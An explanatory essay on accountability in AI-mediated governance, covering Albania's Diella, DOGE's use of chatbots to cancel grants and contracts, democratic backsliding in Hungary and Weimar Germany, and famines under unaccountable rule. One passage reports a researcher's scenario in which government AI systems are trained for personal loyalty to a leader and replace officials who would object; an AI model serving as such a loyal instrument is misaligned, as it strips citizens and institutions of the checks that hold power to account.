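# What the history of unaccountable power suggests about AI-mediated governance

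## What do accountability and AI-mediated governance mean?

*AI-mediated governance* is government that hands parts of its work to artificial intelligence, as governments have begun to do. Some AI systems decide individual cases, such as benefit applications. Others draft policy, advise the officials who make it, or help enforce rules. A related term, *AI-mediated politics*, refers to citizens learning about public affairs, arguing about them and reaching their representatives largely through AI systems.

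Writers on AI risk often argue from history that rulers whom nobody could question or remove have tended to abuse their power, and that AI could weaken the checks that once restrained such rulers. Relevant episodes range from the East India Company's rule in Bengal in the eighteenth century to Robodebt, an Australian scheme of the 2010s that used automated calculations to claim debts from people on welfare. Whether these episodes support the argument depends a good deal on what "unaccountable" means, and people use the word loosely.

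### Bovens's definition and a refused benefit

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to Norman England, where William I required property holders in 1085 to report what they possessed. Subjects then had to account to the king, but the relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Bovens complains that the modern word has become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

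Suppose a welfare office refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit because it calculates that she earns too much. The office is the actor, and the tribunal that hears her appeal is the forum. The office has a legal duty to answer the appeal. This duty distinguishes accountability from public relations, in which the office would explain itself only when it chose to. The office must show the tribunal which figures it used and which rule it applied to them, and defend both. A judge can ask why it treated one overtime payment as regular monthly income. If the judge finds the answer inadequate, the tribunal cancels the refusal and orders the office to pay the arrears.

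Scholars disagree about whether that last step belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the office merely provides information. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still be very good at securing redress, and because one body often asks the questions while another applies the pressure. For example, auditors expose waste, and parliament then presses the minister. The possibility of consequences also affects officials in advance, since those who expect to lose at a tribunal tend to change how they handle claims before they get there.

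Finding the actor can be harder than the example suggests. The caseworker followed guidance that a committee wrote years earlier and relied on income data from the tax authority. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. It existed before AI, which adds more contributors. He describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem. It can hold the whole organisation liable, call the person at the top to account, pick any member to answer for the rest, or judge each official by his or her own contribution. He thinks the third is rarely fair, and he prefers the fourth on moral grounds, although it requires the most investigation.

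### Three directions, and a limit of another kind

Political scientists classify forums by their position relative to the government. In *vertical* accountability, the government answers to voters at elections. In *horizontal* accountability, it answers to other parts of the state, mainly courts, parliaments and auditors. In *diagonal* accountability, the press and civil society question it from outside, and much of their influence comes from giving voters, judges and members of parliament information to act on.

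These differ greatly in how much they can help the woman whose claim was refused. An election decides many issues at once, and her claim will not be one of them. A newspaper can embarrass the office over its overtime rule, but only the tribunal can order it to pay. Bovens has a related doubt about interest groups and citizens' panels, which often lack any power to judge or sanction. He leaves open, as an empirical question, how far they amount to accountability at all.

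Rulers also face limits that involve no forum, called *implicit checks*. They need people to pay taxes, do the state's work and obey orders, but taxpayers can hide income, clerks can work slowly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government may fear these checks more than any tribunal, but they don't give it a duty to explain itself to anyone.

Staffan Lindberg, a political scientist, objects that talk of "actors" and "forums" obscures this boundary between accountability and other constraints on power. The objection has some force, because almost anyone who can hurt a government might pass for a forum if the rest of the definition is ignored. But Bovens does separate accountability from control, which includes orders, budgets and financial incentives, because these direct conduct without making anybody explain it. By the same test, a mutiny is a check on power but not a form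 of accountability, as an appeal hearing is. The difference matters for AI because a state that replaced its clerks and soldiers with machines could lose an implicit check even if every court and election stayed in place. This worries those who argue that states answer to their citizens because they depend on them.

Power is *opaque* when outsiders cannot observe or understand its use, but opaque power can still be accountable. A tax authority may keep its method for spotting fraud from the public, since fraudsters would study it, and still have to show that method to an auditor and defend it before a judge. Power can also be visible and unaccountable, as when an autocrat announces his decrees on television and jails whoever objects. Bovens makes this point when he calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability but no substitute for it, because published information need not reach any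 particular body with the right to question it. Opacity weakens accountability when the forum itself cannot observe or understand how power is used. A judge who cannot understand the fraud method can still cancel a decision, but can no longer tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Three forms of AI mediation

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what options they will face. In his minimal sense, one person has power over another if the first can get the second to do what he or she otherwise would not. The first can do this by making the second's life better or worse, changing the available options, or shaping beliefs and desires. Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are),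 its scope (how much of a life they touch) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). In the welfare office, automation changes concentration most, because a harsh setting in a national system affects every claimant in the country, whereas a harsh caseworker affects only her own caseload.

Lazar also argues that the people who deploy a system hold this power if the system applies fixed rules or stays under their effective control. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale that nobody effectively controls, he thinks the system itself may exercise power, even without consciousness or moral agency. This fits awkwardly with Bovens's scheme, because a tribunal can summon an agency or a minister, but fining or dismissing a model would not deter it.

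**Systems that decide cases** mainly affect the actor and the explanation. If software refuses the housing claim, a supplier built the model, the agency chose the threshold and another department provided the income data, so each can blame the others. A statistical model may also produce a refusal that nobody can explain in terms of the law. This reduces the woman's *contestability*, her practical ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected, even if she keeps a formal right of appeal. Lazar notes that much the same problems arise with simple statistics or hand-written rules. Robodebt, for example, relied on averaged income. Automation can also improve the explanation. Software can log every input, and an auditor can rerun a claim with one figure changed or test a hundred thousand claims for a pattern, neither of which is possible with a caseworker's memory. These checks require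 the agency to give the auditor access.

**Systems that advise officials** do not change which actor must answer for a decision, since a caseworker still signs the letter. But the justification may weaken. If a judge asks why the office refused, the honest answer may be that the system recommended it, and the caseworker may not know on what grounds. It also becomes harder to judge each person by his or her actual contribution, the approach Bovens finds fairest, because the official can blame the advice and the supplier can reply that it was only advice. However, a stored recommendation shows a court what the official had in front of her when she decided, whereas a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. The forum can also use the same tools. A parliamentary committee with a handful of staff might search a ministry's files more thoroughly than it could by hand, and so ask better questions.

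**Systems through which citizens follow politics** influence the forum. Voters who rely on an assistant's summary of a budget debate judge the government on a record that a company's product has selected for them, and they cannot vote the company out. Lazar points out that shifting each voter by even a fraction of a per cent could amount to a great deal of power over an evenly divided electorate under first-past-the-post. He adds that providers already govern their users in a small way when a model refuses a request under ambiguous terms of service and the user has no recourse. The same systems could also strengthen the forum's questioning. Lazar thinks language models might radically empower people who cannot afford professional expertise, provided the models' abilities prove robust. The woman with the refused claim would benefit if an assistant could explain the overtime rule to her and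 help her write the appeal.

### The Emirates and Albania in 2026

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set out a plan to run half of its government services on agentic AI within two years. Agentic systems carry out a chain of steps, such as checking documents and then issuing a permit, without a person directing each one. The deadline is in 2028, so the figure is still a target. It would also count renewing a trade licence the same as refusing a residence visa, although services differ greatly in how they can affect people. The country's rulers inherit their positions, so vertical accountability was already weak. Much would depend on whether people can appeal an automated refusal to a court or an official with the power to reverse it.

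Albania has made a bigger symbolic move, but so far with less substance. Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet that would manage and award all public tenders and free them entirely of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would guard against manipulation.

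The legal arrangement was more modest than the announcement. In two decrees, the president made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure with no constitutional basis. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that Diella is a platform without legal personality or any capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges concluded from this that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility for whatever an authority does through AI stays with the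 body or official that legally holds the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system whose data may have been compromised.

So the court said plainly who the actor is, but it was less willing to act as a forum. The majority held that the decrees addressed one individual and so fell outside its abstract review, and that a fifth of the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. It never ruled on the merits. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Orë's summary, they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as one is more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the dismissal but, according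 to Radio Nacional, thought the majority had ruled on points nobody had raised, which might make it harder for others to raise them later.

The principle also came late. Pérez reported that a year after the appointment, the government had not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella, and Diella's role in procurement was still in development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported an expert's call for a named person to be legally responsible. The previous December, the Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH) and the research group SCiDEV had found a wider gap, in that the country's instruments on AI offered technical guidance without clear legal duties or any mechanism for oversight and responsibility (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025).

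Meanwhile, the people behind the system have faced older forms of accountability. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, and the case had produced no convictions when 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026) summarised the network's findings.

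Rama told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. Some figures support the first claim, but they come from the government itself. In a video message that November, reproduced in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar cited more than 3 million interactions since its launch, help with over 160,000 sealed documents, and a new version 4.0 that takes requests in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. On procurement, it now spoke of "contributing" to reform, which is far less than awarding every tender. The second claim is harder to credit. Bovens distinguishes accountability from responsiveness to citizens' needs, and quicker certificates are a form of responsiveness. They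 would bear on accountability if an auditor or a court received the records behind them, and behind any tender that Diella comes to assess, and had the right to ask about those records.

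## What usually follows when an elected government weakens its checks?

An elected leader can dismantle accountability without breaking the law. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this *executive aggrandisement*. An elected executive weakens the checks on its power one at a time, either by a vote or by decree from a freely elected official. The leader can therefore present every step as something the voters asked for. This process is slower than a coup and leaves the executive in place. It also differs from an executive coup, in which an elected president suspends the constitution outright. Bermeo counts five such coups in democracies during the 1990s but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

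Turkey is her main example. A referendum in 2010 let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. Some of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's other measures reduced the power of unelected generals and officials, so even his critics saw something democratic in them. Opponents of such a government have to decide which step is worth fighting over, and they often disagree. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) draws on sixteen cases and treats this gradualness as a cause of backsliding, because it divides and disorients the opposition. The other two causes he identifies are polarisation and the ruler's control of the legislature.

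### Hungary after 2010

Control of the legislature came first in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in April 2010, which the electoral system turned into just over two-thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament. That was enough to amend the constitution. One clause required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but two-thirds could repeal that clause, and Fidesz did. In April 2011 the governing parties passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on their own votes and without a referendum. Parliament failed as a check at this point because the rules depended on no single party being large enough to change them alone.

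The Constitutional Court could still strike laws down. Fidesz had already changed the procedure for nominating the court's judges in 2010, so that the government no longer needed other parties' agreement. When the court annulled a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws. It then enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and filled the new seats. In the ordinary courts, the government lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed more than two hundred judges at once, many of them in senior posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in November 2012, but by then other people held those posts, and most of the judges didn't get them back. An amendment in 2013 barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments, so Fidesz could now put any law the court objected to into the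 constitution.

A new electoral law of December 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew the districts and increased the advantage of the largest party. The 2014 election still took place and the votes were counted, but Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with 45 per cent of the vote, eight points less than at the previous election.

The media law of 2010 created a regulator, and Fidesz chose all its members for nine-year terms. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than four hundred media outlets to one foundation, and the government exempted the transfer from competition review. From 2020 Orbán governed for long periods by emergency decree, citing first the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine.

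Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by 0.45 after 2009. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks this as the largest fall among the countries whose current decline began from a period of stability. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that several parties compete, but not freely or fairly enough for the country to count as a democracy.

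Their report came out in March 2026. Fidesz lost the election on 12 April to Tisza, the party of a former Fidesz insider named Péter Magyar. Tisza won more than two-thirds of the seats, helped by the advantage that Orbán's electoral law gives the largest party, and Orbán conceded that night. Magyar became prime minister in May with enough seats to amend the constitution, but Fidesz appointees with long terms still held the presidency, the prosecution service and the Constitutional Court. He called on the president to resign. Orbán's appointees can obstruct Magyar for years if he waits for their terms to run out, but if he uses his two-thirds majority to remove them, he confirms that any party of that size may do the same.

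### Germany from 1930 to March 1933

Emergency powers can remove the same checks much faster. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution allowed the president to take whatever measures he judged necessary to restore public order, including suspending basic rights. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could repeal any such measure by a simple majority, but Article 25 let the president dissolve it.

The two articles came into conflict in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to repeal the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again. In the election that followed, the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107, and the Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared what another election would bring. Parliament could still repeal decrees, but its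 members no longer dared to. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees.

Federalism was the next check to fail. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to depose the elected government of Prussia, which covered most of Germany and commanded its largest police force. The Prussian ministers challenged him in court but did not otherwise resist. In October the court ruled partly in their favour but let Papen's commissioners keep control of the administration. So when Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hitler did not have to take the Prussian police from political opponents.

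After the Reichstag building burned on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press and let the police hold people without a judge's review. The courts could no longer protect individuals, and the opposition could no longer campaign. The Nazis still won only 44 per cent of the vote in the 5 March election. Hitler needed two-thirds of the deputies present to pass the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, stormtroopers filled the hall, and the Catholic Centre Party agreed to vote for the act in return for verbal promises. The act passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

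The act had a four-year limit, but the regime renewed it each time it was due to expire. The fire decree had no limit and stayed in force until 1945.

The Enabling Act came three years after the first contested decree, and Hitler had been chancellor for less than two months of that time. He could move quickly because his predecessors had already accustomed parliament to being bypassed. Brüning had used the decrees to get a budget through in a depression and did not intend to create a dictatorship. The German case is more useful for showing how emergency measures pass from the people who first adopt them to others with different aims than for judging how violent the process must be, since Orbán never relied on stormtroopers or mass arrests.

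### How many democracies break down, and how many recover

These two cases are famous partly because they went so far, so finding the usual outcome requires a count that includes less memorable cases. V-Dem marks the start of a possible episode when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.01 in a year. If such falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years, it records an episode of *autocratisation*, a term that also covers autocracies becoming harsher. It treats smaller declines as fluctuations that could come from uncertainty in the ratings.

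*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and Hellmeier, 2021) applied this method to democracies since 1900. Most had avoided such episodes, but this resistance weakened after the Cold War, and there have been 59 episodes since 1993. Once an episode began, only about one in five democracies averted breakdown. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more likely to survive, as were those with a longer record of strong democratic institutions. Wealth helped countries avoid an episode but did not help them survive one.

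The current figures look somewhat better. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025, 28 of which were democracies when their decline began. Fifteen of those 28 (54 per cent) have broken down. The final share will probably be higher, because these episodes are unfinished and V-Dem identified eight of the thirteen surviving democracies only in the past two years.

The four-in-five breakdown rate describes what follows a substantial decline, because a country is counted only after losing a tenth of the whole scale. If a leader packs one court and then stops, or loses the next election, the country may never be counted. Neither figure, then, gives the odds for a government that has just taken its first step against a court. The breakdown rate after a first weakening of checks must be lower, but nobody has a good count of such cases.

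Recovery is also common. V-Dem uses the term *U-turn* for cases where a country starts to democratise again within five years of a decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), another article that Nord led, found that 52 per cent of all episodes of decline since 1900 became U-turns, and 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years. About nine in ten U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it. This is compatible with the one-in-five survival rate, because many of these countries lost their democracy before regaining it, and others were never democracies. These findings also give some support to Bermeo's argument that the newer forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than the coups they replaced.

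How long the recoveries last is less clear. Ten were under way at the end of 2025:

| Course of the recovery | Countries | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turned around before democracy broke down | Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho, Poland | All democracies; Poland still below its 2015 level |
| Broke down, then restored democracy | Bolivia, Mauritius, Zambia | Zambia rated an autocracy again |
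| Improved without restoring democracy | Benin, Thailand | Both autocracies |

Three other U-turns dropped off V-Dem's list that year. Ecuador was losing its gains, the Maldives had slipped after an election in 2023, and Tunisia's improvement had consisted largely of elections that its president held to legitimise his seizure of power. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay by Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, found that most recoveries since the 1990s gave way to renewed decline within about five years. I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* accepts that Brazil turned around but argues that its classification as a democratising country needs qualification. Nord and colleagues themselves call Brazilian society deeply polarised and expect the 2026 elections to be decisive.

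To explain why some countries recover, Nord and Lindberg (2025) stress coordinated resistance within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, of the start of the decline. Hungary took sixteen years, so this can't be a strict deadline. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived with similar ones that did not, and attributes survival to the incumbents' own mistakes. Leaders in both groups attacked the media, civil society and the judges, but where democracy survived, they had also made policy blunders that cost them office. If that is right, the recovery rate partly reflects luck, and a country with a more competent leader would be less likely to recover than the averages imply.

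### Can experts measure backsliding?

All these figures rest on expert judgement. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, compared such ratings with facts that need less interpretation, such as how often incumbents lose elections and by what margin. Little and Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that years of alarming news might have led experts to give lower scores for the same conduct. They did not deny that some countries, including Hungary, had become less democratic.

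V-Dem's researchers replied that countable facts are not neutral either. Researchers who count incumbents' defeats have already decided that defeats are what matters, but modern backsliding works largely through pressure on judges and editors, which leaves election results intact. V-Dem's researchers also tested whether their experts had become harsher and found little evidence that they had.

In Hungary, a regime that V-Dem classed as an autocracy lost an election by a wide margin. This supports Little and Meng less than it first seems to, because V-Dem's category allows for real elections on unfair terms, and an opposition that needed a landslide to be safe is consistent with that. The reply is persuasive about what the countable facts leave out, but less reassuring about the base rates. The same experts' ratings determine both when an episode starts and when a democracy has broken down,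 so general pessimism would inflate the counts of both. The breakdown rates are therefore best read as rough proportions.

The United States is now the biggest test of the method. Nord and colleagues report that its liberal democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop that took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán. Their measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, while their measure for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The electoral scores barely changed, but V-Dem reassesses those only in election years, so they were still based on the 2024 election.

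### The Department of Government Efficiency

Part of the expansion of US executive power in 2025 involved AI. On 20 January, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and cut waste. DOGE placed small teams inside agencies, and its use of AI is the closest thing so far to a test of whether software makes it easier for an elected leader to weaken the checks on their power.

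At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a script that used a language model to identify contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the script gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and that the model sometimes invented the price, valuing some contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. It labeled more than two thousand contracts "munchable", meaning they could be canceled. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. The department defended the exercise and said its staff reviewed contracts before ending them.

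The clearest record comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Evidence from the resulting lawsuits showed that DOGE employees had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked it to answer yes or no, with a brief reason, on whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. One project ChatGPT flagged was a documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust. In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and found that DOGE had no authority to make them.

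Other plans were larger but less certain. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a DOGE tool was meant to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, and that the housing department had already tried it on more than a thousand provisions. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan and that the work was at an early stage.

The president, not the software, gave DOGE its power in all of these cases, and Congress did little to object. The software reduced the number of people the work required. A handful of newcomers could sort over a thousand grants in days without the agency's specialists, whose knowledge would have slowed them down and who might have objected. The court took thirteen months to rule. When Hungary retired judges early, the unlawful act likewise took effect at once, and the ruling came after the damage. Automation can widen the gap between act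 and ruling because it speeds up only the act. Yet the prompts and answers also survived as evidence, so the plaintiffs could show the judge how the government had chosen its targets.

Courts can use such evidence only if the government discloses it accurately. In a separate case over DOGE's access to Social Security records, a district judge found in 2025 that the access probably broke privacy law, but the Supreme Court let the access continue during the litigation. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that some of what it had told the court was wrong, and that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the Social Security Administration had not approved.

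Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described a more extreme version of the problem to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk. A head of state might have government AI systems trained to be loyal to him personally and use them to replace the employees who would have opposed him. There may also be no established way for an AI system to report wrongdoing. DOGE's tools were ordinary chatbots and scripts, and nothing public suggests that anyone trained them for loyalty. The history also suggests a limit to her argument, since a leader may not need machines to obtain obedience. Orbán replaced judges with loyal ones, and most German officials went on working under the decrees. Automation would matter most where officials refuse or where loyal replacements are scarce.

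The law is also unprepared for this. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that American agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the standards courts use to review delegation and agencies' reasons still assume a human official.

An emergency makes all of this worse, because it gives a government grounds to deploy a system before anyone has tested it or settled who may appeal. During the pandemic, Chinese cities used phone health codes to decide who could travel or enter public buildings. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits, although these people posed no health risk. The authorities later punished five officials. Officials could stop people from assembling by changing a setting in simple software built for a legitimate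 purpose, whereas in Germany this had taken a decree and a police force.

The history of DOGE shows how hard it is to say when such a programme has ended. An ordinary executive order set it up as a temporary organisation that would expire on 4 July 2026, inside a renamed technology office with no end date. In November 2025 the government's personnel chief said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity, though some of its staff had moved to other federal posts. The expiry of a legal authority does not by itself delete code, return copied data or rehire the people who used to do the work. When a parliament lets an emergency law lapse, it can normally expect the old procedure to resume. But an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may have no old procedure left, which would give its managers a practical reason to keep the system running.

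## What have governments done when nobody could hold them to account?

Famines give some of the clearest evidence of what governments do when nobody can hold them to account. Harvests fail in every kind of country, but rulers who know that people are starving and want to help can usually limit the deaths by cutting taxes, stopping exports and moving grain. The hungry could neither question nor remove their governments in Bengal in 1769–70 or in China in 1958–62. The East India Company's officials in Bengal knew a good deal about the famine but kept collecting taxes. China's leaders punished people who reported bad news and kept taking grain, setting their demands too high.

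### Bengal under the East India Company

The East India Company was an English trading firm owned by shareholders. In 1765, after it had defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Civil government stayed with the nawab, the province's nominal ruler. Romesh Chunder Dutt, a retired colonial official and Indian nationalist, wrote in *Economic History of British India* (1902) that the Company took the revenue without feeling a ruler's responsibilities, and that the Indian collectors, who saw themselves as the Company's agents, didn't feel them either.

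The rains in Bengal were poor in 1768 and failed in the autumn of 1769. Muhammad Reza Khan, the nawab's deputy, warned the East India Company's council in Calcutta about the drought that September. In December he and a colleague proposed collecting tax in proportion to what each peasant had grown, but the council did not reply. It had already told the directors in London to expect less revenue, without proposing any relief. In the spring of 1770, on Khan's advice, it raised the tax by 10 per cent. In May it reported that over a third of the people in Purnea, one of the worst-hit districts, had died. By September it was pleased to tell London that revenue had fallen less than it feared. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, found that the collections of 1771 had exceeded those of 1768 because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue.

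The council helped pay for rice distribution in a few towns. But it also bought rice for its army, and some Company employees and their Indian agents cornered the grain trade. Dutt reports that the agents forced cultivators to sell the seed for the next harvest. Peasants, spinners and weavers suffered most. Company executives sent £1.086 million to London in 1770–71, according to William Dalrymple's history of the Company, *The Anarchy*, as quoted in The Quint.

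Nobody knows how many people died in the Bengal famine of 1770. East India Company officials guessed that a third of the population, about ten million people, had died, and the Environment & Society Portal gives that as the upper figure. But Bengal had no census, and many of the missing had moved elsewhere. The historian Rajat Datta puts the deaths at about 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible.

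The Company was partly accountable, since its employees answered to the directors and the directors to the shareholders. When the directors learned of the grain dealing, they demanded exemplary punishment for the offenders. A letter took around half a year to reach London, so they could not intervene in time, but the delay does not explain why they left the land tax unchanged afterwards. Shareholders had reason to object to employees who traded on their own account, but high tax revenue paid their dividends. In Indian Link's *The 'ravaging territorial appetites' that finally saw the East India Company cut to size*, Dalrymple says the shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

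He also contrasts Bengal with neighbouring Awadh, where the nawab employed 100,000 people on building works and they survived. That comparison is doubtful, because the best known of these works, the Bara Imambara in Lucknow, dates from a later famine, in 1784. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, argues more generally that historians who blame India's famines on politics overestimate what the state could do, since colonial governments had small budgets, few statistics and little understanding of the monsoon. This is a good defence of the Company's failure to feed every village, but a poor one of the tax, because the same small administration collected nearly all of it.

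### How Parliament took control of the Company

Accounts of the famine reached British readers in 1771. Morrisette's *No Occasion for Coffins* describes a letter from a Company employee that newspapers across London printed. CDSS, a traditional dance and song society, has indexed another letter, from May of that year, in which an officer in Calcutta complained that balls and concerts continued while people lay dying under the windows.

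Parliament intervened only when the Company had run out of money, its share price had crashed, and it needed a loan from the state. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020) describes the rescue as one of the world's first big bailouts, given in exchange for greater parliamentary scrutiny. Members of Parliament had been slow to ask for this scrutiny, some for personal reasons. Lowy Institute's *Book Review*, citing Dalrymple, recounts that men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in Parliament and the support of other members.

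The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general, a council with a majority appointed by London, and a supreme court in Calcutta. It also required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The government could now see much of what the Company was doing, but could not direct it until the India Act of 1784. That act created a Board of Control, which included ministers and could read and rewrite the directors' orders on war, revenue and administration. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision the board had approved, though the directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Gresham College's *This Imperious Company* argues that by the turn of the century the Company was effectively a public-private partnership that governed on the Crown's behalf and paid a steady dividend.

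Punishing individuals proved harder. Edmund Burke led an impeachment of Hastings that lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal. Dalrymple believes Burke chose the wrong man, since much of what the Company did in Bengal happened in spite of Hastings. Parliament took 85 years from the first act to end Company rule altogether. It did so in 1858, after a rebellion across northern India, and gave the Company's powers to a minister.

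Even then, the minister answered to a parliament that Indians did not elect. Roy counts three famines in the last quarter of the nineteenth century that each killed more than a million people. By then British officials in India had to explain themselves to London and could lose their posts, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but the people who went hungry had no part in questioning them.

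### China's Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes, where peasants ate in communal kitchens. The state had banned private grain trading and storage, and it stopped peasants from moving away. So if the state misjudged the harvest, people had almost no food of their own to fall back on.

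Local officials competed to report record crops. The Chinese government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later revised the figure to about 200 million. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao privately about the campaign's failures. Mao circulated the letter to other leaders, dismissed Peng and began a purge of "right opportunists". After that, officials who reported shortages risked being labelled right opportunists themselves. But false reports don't fully explain the famine. In April 1959 Mao himself had passed on a report that some 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. The state then took a larger share of the 1959 harvest than of the previous one, and China kept exporting grain.

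Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 for heavy work and healthy growth. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others. Death rates varied much more between provinces in the famine years than at other times, and they were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, the opposite of what we would expect if people had died simply because their own land was poor.

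They explain this by how the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance from past production, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose one region usually grows 300 kilograms of grain per person and another grows 220, and the state sets quotas of 100 and 20 to leave each with 200. Bad weather then cuts both harvests by 15 per cent, to 255 and 187. If the state still takes its full quotas, the more productive region has less left to eat, with 155 kilograms per person compared with 167 in the less productive one.

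The study covers nineteen provinces. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers estimated production from weather, land and population. They checked the pattern at county level by counting survivors in the 1990 census by year of birth. By a rough calculation, the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. The researchers cite a study by Kung and Chen that attributes about 16 per cent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders. This leaves a large share for other causes, including the diversion of farm labour into industry. On this account, truthful officials would have saved many lives only if the state could also have changed the quotas in time, which Meng and colleagues argue was difficult because of poor communications and political tension.

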